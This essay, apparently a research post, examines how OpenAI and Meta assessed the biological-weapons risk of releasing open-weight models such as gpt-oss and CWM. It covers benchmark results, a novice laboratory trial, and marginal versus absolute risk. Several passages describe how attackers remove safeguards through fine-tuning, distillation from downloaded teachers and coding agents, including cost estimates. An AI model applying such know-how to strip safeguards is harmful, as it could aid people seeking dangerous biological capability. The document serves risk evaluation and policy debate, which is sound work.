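Meta compared CWM with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, three open-weight models that were already available. Some of the biology results are below, in percent, and the first three tests come from SecureBio. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol and ignore harmless changes.

| Test | Human experts | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Better of the other two |
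|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0 | 32.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Human pathogens | 31.0 | 31.2 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.0 | 23.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 |
| BioLP-Bench | Not given | 17.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The margins of error are about 6 to 9 points on the SecureBio tests and about 3 on BioLP-Bench. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models that anyone could already download.

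This is a sensible test for an attacker who uses models as released, and CWM offers that attacker nothing new. Anti-refusal training probably wouldn't have changed the result much, because Meta saw few refusals. The ones it reports came from gpt-oss, which refused 3% to 4% of the questions on two biology tests and would have scored slightly higher if it hadn't refused.

The comparison can't show what CWM could do after training on specialist data. Such training might change the ranking, because student models gain very different amounts from the same data. Meta built CWM for code, so it may have more room to improve in biology than gpt-oss. Meta acknowledges this limitation and plans to include malicious fine-tuning in later evaluations.

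*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compared dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference grew with model size. Leaving out retraining would therefore matter more for a model larger than CWM, which has 32 billion parameters.

### How much expertise retraining takes

A more general weakness of Meta's assumption is that a non-expert can download a model that somebody else has modified. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their refusals removed. Some models may not need modifying. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusal rates for hazardous biology requests varied by more than 90 percentage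 points across 52 open and closed models.

Making a modified version isn't hard either. Researchers at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", and within reach of many capable actors, though RAND's account gives no price. But the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that one common method gives uncertain results on the largest models and often makes them worse. Wallace and colleagues avoided that damage with reinforcement learning, but they had OpenAI's staff and equipment. Removing safeguards without damaging the model may therefore require a different level of skill from simply removing them cheaply.

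AI agents are also lowering the skill needed. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that engineering expertise is a fragile barrier when AI companies are trying to automate AI research. An attacker could have a capable agent do much of the engineering, and would then mainly have to pay for it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists removing safeguards from open-weight biology models as one way such agents could increase risk.

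Meta's assumption also fits poorly with part of its own risk framework, where Meta says it wants to prevent the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled actors, among other outcomes. A skilled biologist may not know how to train models, but a group able to build such a weapon could presumably recruit someone who does.

Neither company imitated the large range of attackers between the two threat models. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 330,000 chip-hours. The Deep Ignorance attack, on much smaller models, took about 34 chip-hours. A competent graduate student could afford that attack and would know how to run it, but would not have OpenAI's teachers or training methods.

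### Reasons to think the data overstates the threat

OpenAI used resources that outsiders didn't have, so its result might exaggerate what outsiders could do. For hacking, it trained gpt-oss on solutions from an unreleased precursor of o3. But gpt-oss didn't improve at all after this training, so the use of a private model can't have inflated the hacking score.

In biology, the teacher model was o3, which OpenAI had already released to the public. The public version would probably have agreed to plant a mistake in an ordinary published protocol, because the request is so harmless.

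The browsing data may have been a bigger advantage. OpenAI had made it for Deep Research, its product for long web searches, and Wallace and colleagues credit browsing with a good part of the biology improvement. To estimate what outsiders could do with a browser, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a similar product that Perplexity appears to have built on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. A lone attacker might not be able to do the same.

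OpenAI could also compare the model's test scores with experts' to find what it lacked. In the initial experiments, debugging was the skill furthest from expert level, so OpenAI made training data for it. An attacker without experts' scores might spend months on the wrong subject. This advantage would have mattered a lot if the targeted data had worked well, but gpt-oss stayed below expert level on debugging anyway, so the advantage didn't make a safe result alarming.

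A third concern is that the training data closely resembled the tests. The training mixture included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, BioLP-Bench, and a data set on practical knowledge that OpenAI had created with Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon also helped make two of OpenAI's four biology tests. Training on similar material can raise a score while adding little useful knowledge, much as training on false papers did in the Deep Ignorance experiments.

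One comparison suggests that the effect was small here. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests but about level with it on average on SecureBio's tests, which don't appear in the list of training data. If the training had mainly taught gpt-oss to do well on OpenAI's tests, it should have done better against o3 on those than on SecureBio's. This is weak evidence, because the tests differ in subject and format.

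### A laboratory trial with novices

The strongest reason to think scores overstate the threat is that answering questions differs from doing laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a non-profit, published the first randomised trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal experience in biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

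In the group with AI models, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only. That is four people against five. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The percentages imply groups of 77 and 76, so the ratio of the completion rates and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79, \qquad 0.79 \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.65} \approx 0.22 \text{ to } 2.8$$

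The models could have cut the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. The trial makes it unlikely that they turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who relied heavily on the models did no better than those who used them sparingly, and both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, points out that someone who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

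Even on written questions, people using a model score lower than the model does alone. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. The novices may have used weaker models. An evaluator who treats a model's own score as a measure of what a novice could do with it will overstate how much the model helps, possibly by a lot.

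The trial is fairly relevant to gpt-oss, because the participants used models from about the same time. It is less relevant to current models, which Torres says seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Luca Righetti, another of the researchers, warns against dismissing the fact that some novices succeeded. The participants worked with a harmless agent, and nobody has publicly tested whether AI helps people make a real pathogen.

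Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with PhDs worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone. Yet every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. Torres says the field doesn't have good data on whether AI gives more help to laboratory experts or to people who are very good at using AI. Without that data, it is hard to choose between OpenAI's assumptions about attackers and Meta's.

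### Reasons to think the data understates the threat

Wallace and colleagues list the small size and limited variety of their training data as a possible cause of underestimation. The experiments on harmless text support this, since scores were still rising after hundreds of millions of generated tokens. But those tests mostly measured recall of facts, and nobody has published a similar curve for debugging protocols. More data would probably have helped gpt-oss somewhat, but how much is unknown.

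They also describe only one main training run in biology. An attacker could try several versions of the data, with different teachers or mixtures, and keep the best model. If the final scores of such runs varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs would score about 4.6 points above the average. The mathematics experiments suggest that changing the teacher could make the spread much wider.

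Repeated runs cost money, and the attacker must be able to tell which model is best. Public tests would help with the kinds of knowledge they cover. For skills that only show up in a laboratory, identifying the best model could be as hard as acquiring the skill.

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably looked safer than they were, and gpt-oss looked further ahead of them. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every comparison model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies the amount of computing such tests require as a general obstacle to evaluating open-weight models. Meta retrained none of the four models it compared, which makes its comparison fairer but could understate the danger of all of them.

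### Teachers that anyone can download

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since OpenAI's study, and some could now serve as teachers. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot acknowledges that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but claims that it beats some advanced closed models in certain areas. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, a few months behind closed models. RAND found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to the leading ones. These assessments use different tests, and Moonshot was judging its own model, but they suggest that open models lag by months rather than years.

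The argument that a private teacher exaggerates the threat is weaker when open-weight models lag private ones by only a few months. If an evaluator trains a model with a private teacher and an equally good open-weight model appears six months later, the result overstates what outsiders can do only for those six months. After that, anyone with enough computing power and skill can do something similar, because the released student model is still available to retrain. An evaluator judging a permanent release should therefore assume that attackers will soon have a teacher as good as the private one.

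Earlier experiments suggest that open-weight teachers are good enough to be useful. DeepSeek models taught hacking skills to much smaller students in Cyber-Zero and in the work on security agents. In the comparison of four teachers for everyday computing tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a better student than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can also remove the refusals from a teacher they have downloaded, which they can't easily do with a closed one.

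However, an attacker who can download Kimi K3 has little reason to retrain gpt-oss with it, since using Kimi K3 directly would usually be simpler. Better open-weight teacher models mainly increase the danger when a small model has its own advantage, such as running on cheap hardware, or when the attacker wants to combine a model with specialist documents. OpenAI's 2025 estimate for gpt-oss may still be roughly right, even though the best model available to an attacker is now far more capable.

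### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI and Meta both relied partly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. Absolute risk is the total danger, regardless of where it comes from. A model can have low marginal risk and high absolute risk if equally dangerous models are already available.

Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose experts agree that a score of 50 on some test is dangerous, the test has a margin of error of 5 points, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Four developers then release models, each scoring 2.5 points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully report no significant increase, yet the fourth model scores 50. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual progress and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

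OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. Nine months later, gpt-oss was itself part of the baseline for CWM. On BioLP-Bench, CWM scored 17.7%, well below gpt-oss at 25.0% but slightly above the other two baseline models. Without gpt-oss in the comparison, CWM would have had the highest score, though its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was within the margin of error.

The unmodified CWM did about as well as human experts on all three SecureBio tests in the table. Multiple-choice results like these don't mean that it could guide someone through making a weapon, and the laboratory trial is a good reason to doubt that it could. Still, under an absolute standard, Meta would have had to address whether expert-level scores are safe. It could avoid that question because it based its conclusion on a comparison with other models.

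OpenAI also used absolute standards, comparing gpt-oss with human experts and with o3, which it had placed below High. It gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. But that could also be a reason to give marginal risk less weight. A release can't be reversed when better teachers and agents arrive, so the developer has to consider how dangerous the model could become as well as how it compares with its rivals today.

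The right absolute thresholds remain unsettled. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open releases. If every developer had to meet the same fixed threshold, a competitor's earlier release would no longer make a model look acceptable.

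### What developers do now

Most developers of open-weight models do less than OpenAI did in 2025. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches, numbered from PE1, for risks specific to open weights that evaluations designed for closed models miss. Only one family met PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

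These totals combine several practices, so they don't show how many developers retrained a model before releasing it. But they make it hard to call Meta's report unusually lax. Meta published its assumptions about the attacker, its refusal rates and its margins of error, so readers can work out what the missing retraining might have changed.

Governments don't seem to be filling the gap. The American government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, including the capable Chinese ones that many American start-ups use (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).
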